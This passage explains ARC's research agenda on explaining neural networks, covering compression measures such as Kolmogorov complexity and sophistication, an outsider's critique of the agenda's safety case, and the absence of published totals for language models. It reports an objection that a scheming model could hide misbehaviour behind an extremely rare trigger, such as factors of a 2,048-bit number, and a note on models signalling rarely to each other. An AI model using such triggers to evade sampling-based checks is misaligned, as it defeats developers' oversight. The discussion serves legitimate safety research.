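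The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians both find and explain surprising patterns by hand, so Christiano hopes that gradient descent can explain what gradient descent has found. He puts the odds of this below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete, and thinks that if the agenda fails, ARC will quite possibly know within 6 to 12 months. Matolcsi gives the full plan practically no chance.

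### Structure as compression

An algorithm that records structure during training needs a format for it. Winer reports ARC's current best guess that certain kinds of compression convey structure best. The guess draws on two ideas from computer science.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x on some fixed general-purpose computer. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A million random digits usually have a complexity of about a million, because no program does much better than quoting them. So K(x) measures how incompressible a string is, which is different from how much structure it has. The random digits have high complexity, but the only thing worth knowing about them is that they are random.

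Sophistication tries to measure the structure alone. It is the length of the shortest program that describes a set S containing x, where S must be small enough that

length of the program + log₂(size of S) ≈ K(x)

The program captures the structure of x, and the remaining log₂(size of S) bits, which look random, identify x within S. The random digits belong to the set of all strings of their length, and the million zeros form a set of one. Both sets take very few bits to describe, so both strings have low sophistication, although their complexities are very different. The two terms on the left correspond to the two parts of an MDL message.

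Sophistication measures how long a pattern takes to describe, while surprise accounting measures how unlikely the pattern was, so the two can differ greatly. If ARC's Boolean circuit were scaled up from 8 inputs to about a million with the same De Morgan pattern, its wiring would involve about 6.3 million yes-or-no choices, and the pattern would fix half of them. The surprise of the explanation would then be 3.1 million bits, one for each choice that had to come out right. A program that describes the pattern might take only a few thousand bits, so the circuit's sophistication would be at most about that. (These numbers are again a separate calculation.) Length matters more if an explanation only has to convey structure to an estimator, but the 3.1 million bits are the relevant figure for deciding whether it accounts for all the selection that produced the circuit.

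No program can compute either of these quantities in general, because the shortest program might run for any length of time. Counting only programs that finish within a set number of steps avoids this problem. Running time also matters for the advice. AlphaZero, a game-playing network from DeepMind, learned entirely by playing against itself, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce it. That description is very short, but using it means repeating the whole training. Winer suggests that good advice might consist of a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before.

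One of Hilton's readers had already described the fine-tuning idea as scoring an explanation of a rare behaviour by its complexity for someone who already has the explanation of the model's general performance.

Winer calls many of these thoughts half-baked. ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and he writes that continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag".

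### Solid mathematics and an unclear safety case

In *ARC's research agenda* (2026), a mathematician moving into AI safety assesses the programme as an outsider, and discloses an unsuccessful application to work with ARC. The essay praises the comparison with sampling and the proofs about wide random networks as solid mathematics on well-posed, open problems. But it finds no concrete proposal for the goals that would make the work matter for safety: estimating rare catastrophes on real inputs, noticing when a model produces a good-looking output for an unusual reason, and defining what a model should be aligned to. It also notes that researchers can train networks with ARC's estimator, so the clearest result so far could advance AI capabilities as much as safety.

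The essay adds its own objection to Winer's line between nature and the model. Users paste a model's answers back in as questions, search tools return pages that models wrote, and agents read messages from other agents. Optimized systems therefore produce more and more of the data that Winer considers safe to sample. The essay accepts that sampling such data still works, but argues that the samples no longer show what people want. One could add that sampling works only for common inputs, so rare inputs raise the same problem as rare behaviour. If another model sends a particular signal once in a billion messages, a sample of a million messages misses it 99.9% of the time.

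The essay also reports Matolcsi's objection that a scheming model could wait for an extremely rare trigger, such as the correct factors of a 2,048-bit number that nobody can factor. No sample would contain the trigger, and the true probability of misbehaviour would be below any threshold that developers could sensibly set.

ARC doesn't appear to have replied to the essay, but its researchers concede several of the points elsewhere. Winer writes that he can't begin to articulate how detecting unusual reasons would work, and he thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is choosing what to align to. The dispute is largely about how valuable research is when it's unlikely to succeed. The essay advises mathematicians who want a solution within a few years to look elsewhere. Christiano sees ARC as a backup for the 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman,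 and estimates that its work over the next few years could lower the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%.

### No total for any language model

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a total surprise for any language model, and there is none on ARC's blog. Christiano writes that he can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves simple random maths problems but can't deduce the rate from its weights. He adds that ARC can't yet meet its own standard "even for the simplest networks", and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

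A commenter on his post claimed to have done that for the 432-parameter network, with an instrument that also works on language models of up to 72 billion parameters. The code is private. The claimed accuracy, 0.953019, matches the sampled accuracy in all six digits. This suggests that the method sorted the errors in that same sample, since an independently deduced accuracy would normally differ slightly from a sampled one. The summary of the instrument describes how much each component contributes to a given output but gives no totals in bits.

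An explanation of a language model would need a lower total than a list of the model's weights. For Bushnaq and colleagues' 67-million-weight model, the list takes 2.1 billion bits at 32 bits per weight. The model reduces the surprise of each token of text from 15.6 bits to 3.9, so the list saves more bits than it takes up after about 180 million tokens. Even a perfect explanation would leave the 3.9 bits per token, because they reflect how unpredictable the text is to the model. Explaining the average loss as a single number would avoid this remainder, but the total would then need a margin of error for the estimate, as it did for the arithmetic circuit. There is also no usable target for the explanation's length, because Scherlis and Belrose's estimate of the bits of optimization for a model half the size was larger than the list of that model's weights.
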